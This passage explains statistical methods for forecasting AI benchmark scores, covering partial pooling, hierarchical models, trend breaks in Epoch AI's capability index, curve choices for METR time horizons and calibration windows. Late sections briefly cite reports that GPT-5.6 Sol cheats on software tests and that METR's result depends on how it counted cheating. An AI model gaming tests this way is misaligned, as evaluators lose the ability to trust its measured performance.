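A flat prior does little to counter this. If we drew abilities and difficulties at random from Epoch AI's uniform priors, only about 5% of the resulting scores would lie between 10% and 90%. So under these priors, very easy and very hard benchmarks are not unusual. This has little effect on most benchmarks, because their scores narrow down the difficulty. Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which protects the ability estimates, but a new benchmark may still have no scores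 in that range.

The forecaster can do better with a prior based on how hard earlier benchmarks were when they came out. Suppose their difficulty averaged 15 points above the frontier, with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate from the new benchmark's own scores is 38 points, with a standard error of 12. The weight on this estimate is 100 / (100 + 144) = 0.41, so the pooled difficulty is 24 points above the frontier. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the best score will reach 50% after about 1.7 years instead of 2.7.

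The difficulties of earlier benchmarks should come from the latest fit, because estimates made soon after release have the same bias. The forecaster should also include unsolved benchmarks, with their large standard errors. Benchmarks on which models now do well have the most precise difficulty estimates, but using only those would leave out the hardest benchmarks and make the average difficulty too low.

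Ho and colleagues suggest that forecasts based on general ability could be especially useful for benchmarks with few results, but only if a single ability describes those benchmarks well. Otherwise, they say, it may be better to extrapolate each benchmark's own scores. In their data, general ability explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures don't show how well such forecasts would work for a new benchmark with only three results, which may also cover an unusual subject.

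### When benchmarks are not exchangeable

Partial pooling assumes that the benchmarks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any scores, the forecaster has no reason to expect a higher slope or difficulty from one benchmark than from another. Difficulty violates this assumption. Designers build new benchmarks to be hard because models have saturated the old ones, and Ho and colleagues estimate that benchmark difficulty has risen over time. Krakauer calls the changing set of informative benchmarks a "moving battery".

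Suppose benchmarks from 2021, 2023 and 2025 have difficulties of 100, 125 and 150, and a 2026 benchmark has an estimated difficulty of 165 with a standard error of 20. A forecaster who ignores the dates pools this estimate with the earlier benchmarks' mean of 125 and spread of 25, which gives a difficulty of 149. A line through the three earlier difficulties predicts 162.5 for 2026. If benchmarks typically fall within 10 points of that line, pooling the estimate with this prediction gives 163. Ignoring the dates lowers the pooled difficulty by 14 points, so the forecast reaches a given score about a year too early.

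To detect this problem, the forecaster can plot how far each benchmark's own estimate is from the group mean against the benchmark's release date. If the newest benchmarks all fall on the same side of the mean, the model should let the mean vary with release date. The benchmarks then need to be exchangeable only after adjusting for age. The earlier prior, which measured difficulty relative to the frontier at release, makes the same correction.

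Akhtar and colleagues modelled which benchmarks become saturated and found that a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. Task format had no strong effect once they controlled for other factors. Their model ranked saturated benchmarks above unsaturated ones about 98% of the time. However, models have had longer to improve on old benchmarks, so the effect of age doesn't directly show how hard those benchmarks were at release. The number of questions is a natural predictor of noise, because shorter tests give noisier scores.

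The source of a benchmark's scores may also predict how noisy they are. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande among the benchmarks for which Epoch uses developer-reported scores. Developers may use different prompts and settings, so these scores could be noisier than those from a single evaluator. The forecaster can give the two groups of benchmarks separate noise distributions and check whether their medians differ.

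### Unusual domains and small groups

Pooling can also hide a real difference between domains. Suppose loadings have a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, and spatial reasoning has an estimated loading of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. The estimate and the mean each get a weight of 0.5, so the pooled loading is 0.65. If the true loading is 0.3 and the shared trend rises by 15 points in a year, a spatial-reasoning benchmark with a slope of 0.12 will go from 20% to 30%. The pooled loading gives a forecast of 45%.

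A single error of this size could have many causes. But if forecasts for most of the domain's benchmarks are too high year after year, pooling is probably pulling the loading up too far. The forecaster can replace the normal distribution of loadings with a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. This pulls loadings near the mean toward it about as much as before but pulls distant ones less, provided the data are precise enough to show that they are distant.

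The spread of 0.2 is hard to estimate from a few domains. If three loadings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the true spread runs from 0.10 to 1.26, even if the loadings are known exactly. For forty benchmark slopes with a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval runs only from 0.04 to 0.06. As the assumed spread across domains increases from 0.10 to 1.26, the weight on the spatial-reasoning estimate rises from 0.2 to almost 1, and the forecast falls from 54% to 31%.

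A simple estimate of the spread can be zero, because subtracting the average s² sometimes leaves nothing positive. The forecaster then pools completely without having chosen to. The forecaster can check how much the prior on the spread matters by doubling and halving its scale and comparing the forecasts. With three domains, the forecasts will often change noticeably, and the final interval should include that variation.

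Benchmarks within a domain can be scarce too. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for a domain only if the domain has at least two benchmarks, because the results would otherwise be too noisy. A hierarchical model can produce an estimate for a domain with one benchmark, but most of the information in that estimate comes from other domains.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend hierarchical models for these situations. They developed their framework at the UK AI Security Institute and describe its estimates as robust even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The institute's short summary of the work, also titled *HiBayES*, notes that solving a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators often have to use small samples.

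The first example has plenty of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% and 84%, close to the plain averages. The two methods differ more on overall accuracy. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domains. This prevents the larger domain from dominating, although a simple average of the two domain scores would give nearly the same result.

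The prior in this example strongly favors small differences between domains. It is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability on spreads below 0.2 logits. The two domains are 1.8 logits apart, but with thousands of answers the prior hardly affects their estimates. With 20 answers per domain and the same accuracies, it would pull both estimates to just over 60%. They would be stable mainly because the prior would remove most of the difference between the domains.

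In a second example, Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks and found similar differences with a hierarchical model and with standard t-tests. The third example is closer to a low-data setting. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, with ten attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks, models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which allows for such clustering, fitted much better than one that treats attempts as independent draws. Buran and Čadek found the same on a mathematics competition and a test of tool use.

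Even the GAIA data contain 11,650 attempts. None of the three examples tests the framework on a small dataset where the right answer is known, so the claim about fewer than 20 data points is based mainly on general statistical theory. The simulation by Lee and colleagues is more direct evidence that pooling helps with sparse data, although it favoured their model.

### When sampling gets stuck

Small groups also make hierarchical models harder to fit. The domains' loadings can take many values when the spread between domains is large, but they must be almost equal when it is close to zero. A chain whose steps suit the wide region will overshoot the narrow one, so it may never sample values where the domains are nearly identical. The usual signs are divergences, a low effective sample size for the spread, and trace plots (graphs of successive draws) in which a chain stays at one value for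 a long time.

Luettgau and colleagues avoid this with a non-centred parameterisation. Instead of sampling each domain's loading directly, the forecaster writes its logarithm as

ln λ_d = mean + spread × z_d

and samples z_d from a standard normal distribution. The loadings have the same prior as before, but z_d keeps the same range whether the spread is large or small. With a lot of data in every group, sampling the loadings directly can work better, so it's worth trying both if the checks fail.

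Changing the parameterisation doesn't help if several quite different sets of parameters fit the data equally well. Each chain may then settle on a different solution and look stable on its own, but R̂ will be far above 1.01. More draws won't fix this, so the forecaster has to add information, such as the ordering assumptions used in the four-axis index, or simplify the model. Averaging the chains would be misleading, because the number of chains that reach a solution depends partly on where they started and doesn't measure how probable that solution is.

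## Checking whether the trend has changed

The priors in the previous section gave the shared trend a single rate of increase. If the rate changed, a model with one rate averages the old and new rates, and its forecasts get further off every year. A forecaster therefore has to look for breaks in the trend and work out what kind of change each one was.

### Jumps and faster rates

A trend line with a break at date T has the equation

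ability = a + b · t + J · [t ≥ T] + c · max(0, t − T)

Here, a is the starting level and b is the original rate. The square bracket equals 0 before T and 1 afterwards, so J is a one-off jump. The last term starts growing at T, so c is the change in the rate.

Suppose frontier ability has risen by 8 ECI points a year, with records of 118, 122, 126 and 130 at half-year intervals, and the next record is 140 instead of 134. If this was a one-time jump of 6 points, the old rate continues and the frontier will reach 148 a year later. If the rate rose to 20 points a year, it will reach 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.12, the predicted score would be 44% after a jump and 77% at the faster rate. The record of 140 fits both explanations, but the next record, half a year later, should be about 144 after a jump and 150 at the faster rate.

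Forecasters often fit a continuous line, which leaves out the jump term J and can make a jump look like a faster rate. If the sixth record is 144, the best-fitting continuous line for all six records bends between the third and fourth, before the jump happened, then rises by 14 points a year. It forecasts 159 for the following year, while the old rate gives 152.

To find T, the forecaster tries every plausible date and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors (RSS). A line with a break always fits at least as well as one without, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

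BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + p · ln(n)

Here n is the number of records, p is the number of parameters, and lower values are better. A continuous break adds two parameters, its date and the change in rate. To be worth including, it has to reduce the RSS by about a third with 13 records, or about a fifth with 30. This penalty is probably too light, because random scatter is more likely to look like a break when many dates are tried.

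### Quick detection and false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested how soon a forecaster could notice that the rate of progress had doubled. They simulated models whose abilities rise steadily and then accelerate at a known date, and benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. A typical simulation covered ten years and included 600 models and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated abilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one break to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was high enough relative to the slope before it.

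With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

The method also gave false alarms, flagging an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where the rate of progress was constant. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress recently doubled in speed, and the method would detect a real doubling 90% of the time. At the average false alarm rate, one alarm would raise the probability to only 21%, and a second alarm from independent data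 would raise it to 38%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

On real data, the method put a break in April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate is 1.95 times the old one, just under the threshold of 2, so strictly it didn't count as a detection. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. An analysis by Epoch AI also found a break in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 ECI points a year, but it used much of the same data, so it adds little independent support. The same analysis found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which is better corroboration because METR runs its own tasks.

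The spring date is puzzling because OpenAI released the first reasoning models only in September 2024. One possible explanation is the effect in the example, where a continuous line bent before the jump. Another is that non-reasoning models were already improving faster. In the ECI table from Epoch AI, the top score among non-reasoning models rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, and then 11 points in the year to February 2025. The first figure depends heavily on GPT-4, whose 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Even if GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of that interval, progress in the second year was nearly twice as fast as in the first.

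### Eight curves on four measures

A curve with a break in its trend can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. In the equations, t is the number of years since the first observation and y is the measure of ability.

| Curve | Equation | Progress over time |
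|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and one for the others | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break, chosen by BIC | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up, depending on p |
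| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Speeds up by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

None of these curves allows for a gradual slowdown, so the comparison tests whether and how progress has sped up, but not whether it is about to level off.

The comparison used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two that Epoch AI built from results on individual questions. One of these two covers mathematics and combines MATH Level 5, the OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath with results from MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions. The other covers version 2 of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

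For each measure, Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to the data up to an early cutoff and predicted everything that came later. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. This is called expanding-window cross-validation. The main score, chosen in advance, was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff.

| Measure | First cutoff | Best curve |
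|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Reasoning split |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Reasoning split |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Reasoning split |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | Straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved about two to three times as fast. Comparing two DeepSeek models gives an idea of the size of the initial jump. DeepSeek-V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it and released less than a month later, has 139.7. The difference of 6.6 points is almost half a year of progress at the current rate.

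The results held up in four versions of the data: only record-setting models, all main releases from three leading developers, the best score to date on each day, and straight lines drawn between records. The last version prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few data points. It left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and recorded which curve did best. For each of the three measures, several other accelerating curves also performed well. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not exactly how fast it is now.

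The split also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses a label for every model, which marks when a new kind of model arrived. A forecaster can use such a label only once the new models exist, so nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024. The result is a reason to adopt a split soon after a visible technical change, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted this one. The label is also imprecise. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, began to use more computing power per answer and trained models to reason at length.

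WeirdML, the exception, showed no acceleration. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

### When only some domains speed up

The three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. This makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, the mix of benchmarks in an index affects how large the break in the shared trend appears.

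Suppose mathematics, coding and vision all gain 1 unit of ability a year, and then mathematics and coding double their rates while vision's stays the same. If eight of ten equally weighted benchmarks cover mathematics or coding, the index rises by 1.8 units a year. For a mathematics benchmark with a score of 20% and a slope of 2, the index's rate gives a forecast of 90% for next year, close to the 93% that the true rate gives. For a vision benchmark with the same score and slope, the forecast is also 90%, but the true rate gives 65%. The error is largest in the domain with the fewest benchmarks, where the forecaster is also least likely to notice it.

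In the shared-trend equation, a break can be a change in the shared trend g(t), a domain loading λ_d or a domain deviation u_d(t). If mathematics gained 2 units last year instead of the usual 1, any of these changes could explain it. The table shows what each explanation implies for next year on a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark, both with scores of 20% and slopes of 2.

| Where the forecaster puts the break | Mathematics in a year | Coding in a year |
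|---|---|---|
| Shared trend: g now rises twice as fast | 93% | 93% |
| Loading: mathematics now responds twice as strongly | 93% | 65% |
| Deviation that wanders: mathematics keeps its lead | 65% | 65% |
| Deviation that halves every year | 40% | 65% |

The model represents a one-off jump as a deviation and a faster rate as a change in g or in a loading. If g had changed, coding should also have sped up, so the forecaster can check last year's coding scores to see whether g is a plausible explanation. To distinguish a new loading from a jump in the deviation, the forecaster needs at least one more year of mathematics scores or outside knowledge, such as whether developers are still scaling up the method that caused the change.

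Changing a loading takes some care. If the forecaster simply replaces λ_d with a larger number at date T, the new loading also multiplies all the progress that g made before T, which creates a jump. Applying the change only to later progress avoids this:

ability in domain d after T = λ_d · g(t) + δ_d · (g(t) − g(T)) + u_d(t)

Here δ_d is the change in domain d's loading. The δ_d should average zero across domains so that g captures any acceleration common to all of them. They can also be partially pooled like other parameters, which keeps a new δ small until its domain has enough scores to support a larger one.

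A reasonable starting point for the 2024 break is to let g speed up somewhat less than the ECI did and to give mathematics and coding positive δ's. WeirdML alone isn't enough evidence that every other domain kept its old rate.

### Exponential or sigmoid growth

A forecaster who accepts that progress sped up in 2024 still has to choose a curve for the years ahead. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The LessWrong reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did not establish which of its four curves was best. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points. The table shows when three of the curves reach horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.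 Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated programming.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

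The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either threshold. The dates forecast by the straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months for the first threshold and by more than two and a half years for the second, so the choice of curve matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

This result seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that accelerating curves beat a straight line on the same measure, but the main reanalysis covers only AI models in the newer version of METR's data. That data begins around the 2024 break, so the break can't show up as a bend. When the author added older AI models, a kink appeared that none of the four smooth curves matched well, and they still fitted about equally well. He didn't try a line with a break because the statistical models take a long time to fit.

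In a comment on the post, METR's Thomas Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. There is also a theoretical argument that growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point, because an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite time horizon. METR (2026) considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply growth would accelerate.

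Small changes in the analysis can also alter the recent part of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting method lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the whole series, but it changes the estimated curvature because it affects mainly the latest points.

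Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) take the opposite view in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

Much of this difference comes from how the two curves were fitted. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a 200-minute horizon by 10% adds 400 to the sum of squares, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds only 4, so the sigmoid mainly describes the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that it measures only the fit to past data. Their curve's turning point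 also falls just five months before the last model in the data, and Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to place the turning point near the time of the forecast, which is another reason for caution.

Later results contradict this sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so it can at most double after that point. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of 293 minutes. If the curve passes near that value, its ceiling is below 586 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes in February 2026. Horizons this long have wide error margins, but the ECI supports the same conclusion. One doubling corresponded to about 5 ECI points when the index was launched, and the ECI record rose by 15 points between June 2025 and June 2026.

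Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which later results haven't ruled out. It multiplies base-model ability by a reasoning factor, with each following its own sigmoid. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. In their account, reasoning sustained overall growth after base models slowed, and continuing that growth will require another breakthrough of similar size once reasoning slows too.

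They support this with a theorem about products of equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, each sigmoid's growth rate falls from 1 to 0 as it passes its inflection point. The product's growth rate is the sum of these rates, so with two components it falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0. This shows how staggered technologies can delay a plateau. However, progress sped up on a logarithmic scale in 2024, which the simplified product can never do. Their fitted model can, because its reasoning factor applies only to reasoning models.

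The two-part model and METR's exponential curve give similar forecasts until about July 2026 and diverge afterwards. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released that month, doesn't show which is more accurate because it depends so heavily on how METR counted cheating. For a forecast of a year or less, an exponential curve with wider intervals is probably adequate. For longer forecasts, a forecaster should give some probability to a plateau and not rely on how well each curve fits past data.

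### A scale without natural units

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) was larger in minutes than all earlier progress combined, but it was 1.3 doublings. Growth that is exponential in minutes is linear in doublings, so whether progress is speeding up depends on which unit the forecaster uses.

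The ECI's units depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, with only the slope and difficulty varying. A different curve would give different distances between models. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variance in scores and the logistic curve explained 86.4%, a difference too small to choose between them. Lewis considers this a minor problem because both curves give similar overall trends.

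A smooth change of units can bend a straight line but can't put a sharp kink in it, so the 2024 break can be an artefact only if the measure itself changed at about that time. Lewis thinks it may have. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep if the ECI is fitted without its penalty on large parameters.

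A change in what the benchmarks measure could create an apparent acceleration. Suppose reasoning ability always improves by 2 units a year and factual recall by 0.5. If the early benchmarks measure 80% recall and 20% reasoning, the index rises by 0.8 a year. If the later ones measure 20% recall and 80% reasoning, it rises by 1.7 a year. The index's growth rate more than doubles, although neither ability is improving faster than before.

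Lewis suggests a similar effect in METR's data, which combine very short software tasks with longer ones. Progress seems to accelerate around when models have solved most of the short tasks. If success on the longer tasks rises more steeply with ability, steady progress would look faster from then on. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so this effect would not apply to it.

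However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that without the short tasks, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole suite since 2019. If the join between the two sets of tasks had caused a large acceleration, removing the short tasks should have made a bigger difference. The paper's data end in early 2025, so this check covers only the start of the faster period.

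The jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 can't be due to a stretched part of the ECI scale, because other non-reasoning models moved through the same range in small steps, from 134.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 four months later. The jump could still reflect a set of benchmarks that favours reasoning. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because steeper benchmarks are equally compatible with a real acceleration that the ECI measures correctly. He didn't refit the index separately to older and newer benchmarks, partly because each fit would have less data and might miss a real break.

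In the comments on his post, one reader replied that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees that they have no natural units. Another said that engineers judge a measure by whether it predicts outcomes they care about. The second reply is a fairly good answer for benchmark forecasting, because the forecast is a score, which has definite units. If two forecasters use different ability scales but both predict 60% on the same benchmark, it doesn't matter which scale shows an acceleration.

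The shift towards reasoning benchmarks is a more serious problem because it could lead forecasters to expect faster progress on every benchmark. Domain loadings remove much of this problem by giving reasoning and recall separate rates of progress. Forecasters can also estimate the break using a fixed set of benchmarks where models from before and after it score in the middle range, and check that including the break reduces errors in predicted scores as well as in the index.

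### Has the rate changed since?

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Thirteen models set records in this period, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is just enough to test for another break in the trend.

A single line through the thirteen records rises by 14.2 points a year and has an RSS of 14.7. The best continuous line with one break rises by 12.6 points a year until late October 2025 and by 17.3 afterwards, and has an RSS of 10.5. This is 29% lower, slightly short of the one-third reduction that BIC requires, so the single line is still preferable.

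The faster rate also depends on the least certain estimates. Claude Fable 5 has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and the estimates for the latest models may share errors because those models have scores on many of the same new benchmarks.

There is no sign of a slowdown either. By early August 2026, no later model had beaten Claude Fable 5, although Claude Opus 5 came within a point of it in July. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained only about 2 points since Fable 5 set the record. There was also a gap of more than three months between the records of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the trend did not change lastingly then.

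The possible acceleration makes a modest difference to a forecast one year ahead. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.12 and a current score of 50%, the forecast is 85% at a rate of 14.2 points a year and 89% at 17.3.

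## Choosing the calibration window and weighting old data

After a break in the trend, older scores reflect a rate of progress that may no longer apply. A calibration window that includes too many of them gives the trend an outdated slope, but a window that is too short may leave so few scores that the slope depends mostly on noise.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports doubling times for the 50% time horizon since three different dates. The last column of the table extrapolates each rate one year ahead from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in that release.

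| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

For the middle doubling time, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts of 57 to 26 hours, respectively. The choice of window therefore adds more uncertainty than this interval covers.

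These figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so the doubling times in the table are probably slightly too short. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes. From there, the three rates give 379, 431 and 519 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 73 days later. METR measured 719 minutes, but the estimate fell to 431, the same as the middle forecast, when METR left out the publicly available tasks.

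The next record also fit the fastest rate best. From 293 minutes, the three rates reach 16 hours after about eleven, seven and five months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, less than six months after the release of Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model*, Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and all three one-year forecasts are above that limit, so the current tasks can't be used to tell which forecast is right.

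### How an old rate affects the slope

When a forecaster fits a straight line by least squares, the slope is a weighted average of the rates of progress at every moment in the window. Let x be a moment's position in the window, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the scores are evenly spaced, the rate at x has a weight of

6x(1 − x)

The weight is highest in the middle of the window and zero at both ends, because progress at a given moment raises all later scores relative to all earlier ones. Progress in the middle separates two large groups of scores, while progress near the end raises only the last one or two.

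If a share q of the window comes after a break, the new rate's total weight is the sum of these weights over the last part of the window:

weight of the new rate = ∫ 6x(1 − x) dx from 1 − q to 1 = q²(3 − 2q)

The new rate gets half the weight if half the window falls after the break, 16% if a quarter does, and 3% if a tenth does. A long window therefore responds very slowly to a recent change.

Noise has the opposite effect. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ, and r models a year enter a window of L years, the slope's standard error is approximately

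σ · √(12/r) / L^1.5

Doubling the window reduces the standard error by a factor of 2.8. Having twice as many scores reduces it by a factor of 1.4, and spreading them over twice the time reduces it by a further factor of 2.

Suppose there are six releases a year and the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year exactly one year ago, as in the break Ho and colleagues found. The table combines the two sources of error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

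| Window | Weight of the new rate | Error from the old rate | Total slope error, noise 0.1 | Total slope error, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 2 years | 50% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 years | 26% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The one-year window is best with a noise of 0.1 and the two-year window with a noise of 0.2, but windows in between do better still. With a noise of 0.1, a 16-month window has an error of 0.11. It includes four months from before the break, but these are at the edge of the window, where the old rate gets little weight, and the extra length reduces the standard error considerably. In 2007, Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann argued that this holds for regression forecasts in general, and that even a forecaster who knows the date of a break can often reduce the error by including some data from before it.

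The right noise level to assume depends on what the forecaster is fitting. The thirteen ECI records since September 2024 scatter around their trend line by about 1.2 points, or 0.05 in Ho and colleagues' units, which favours a short window for the overall frontier. Estimates for a single domain with a few benchmarks are noisier and need a longer window.

### The level at the end of the line

A forecast also needs a starting level, and a single line fitted across a recent speed-up ends too low. In the example, the two-year line ends 0.08 units below the frontier's true ability today, and the three-year line ends 0.15 units below it. The gap grows over the following year because the slope is also too low. The next table gives the total error one year ahead in ECI points, at about 24 points per unit.

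| Window | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 2 years | 6.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 3 years | 9.7 points | 10.2 points |

The best windows are the same as before, but long windows now look worse. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.12 and a true expected score of 50% today, the frontier will reach 88% in a year. Even without noise, the two-year window gives a forecast of 78% and the three-year window gives 70%.

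The forecaster can remove the error in the level by starting the forecast from the latest score instead of the end of the fitted line. With a noise of 0.1, this reduces the three-year window's error from 9.7 to 6.6 points. It hardly changes the one-year window's error, because that line already ends at about the right level. But the latest score is noisy, and if it is a record it tends to be too high. Starting between the latest record and the fitted line is therefore a reasonable compromise.

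### How fragile short windows are

Errors in the newest scores change the fitted rate much more when the window is short. Excluding the public tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, or 0.74 doublings. If Opus 4.6 is the last of six evenly spaced models in a one-year window, that change lowers the fitted rate by 0.63 doublings a year. In a three-year window with eighteen models, it lowers the rate by 0.08 doublings a year.

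The newest horizons are also among the least certain. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It finds that noise in task lengths probably makes the 50% horizons of the most capable models too long. One method suggests a correction of about 30%, but anything from no correction to 60% is plausible.

When METR switched to the new set of tasks, the doubling time fell from 108.9 to 88.6 days for data since 2024, and from 165.3 to 130.8 days for data since 2023. Starting from the same 320-minute time horizon, the one-year forecast based on data since 2024 rises from 54 to 93 hours. The doubling time for data since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. However, METR couldn't re-test the models from before 2023 and kept their old estimates, which makes the long series look more stable than it otherwise would.

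Changing the window can reverse the direction of a trend. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how the price of using AI models changed after adjusting for their ability, measured from benchmarks. For the price per completed task, he fitted one regression to all the months and two others in rolling windows of 7 and 13 months.

| Window | Months covered | Yearly change in log price | 95% interval |
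|---|---|---|---|
| All months pooled | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13 months | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The central estimates range from prices more than doubling in a year to falling by 38%. But every interval includes zero change, so the data don't show whether the price rose or fell. The first version of the paper claimed that the price per task had stopped falling, and the current version withdraws that claim.

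The three estimates also cover different months. A rolling window produces its first result only once it is full, so the estimate from the longest window reflects just four months of change, scaled up to a year. A forecaster comparing windows should use forecasts for the same dates.

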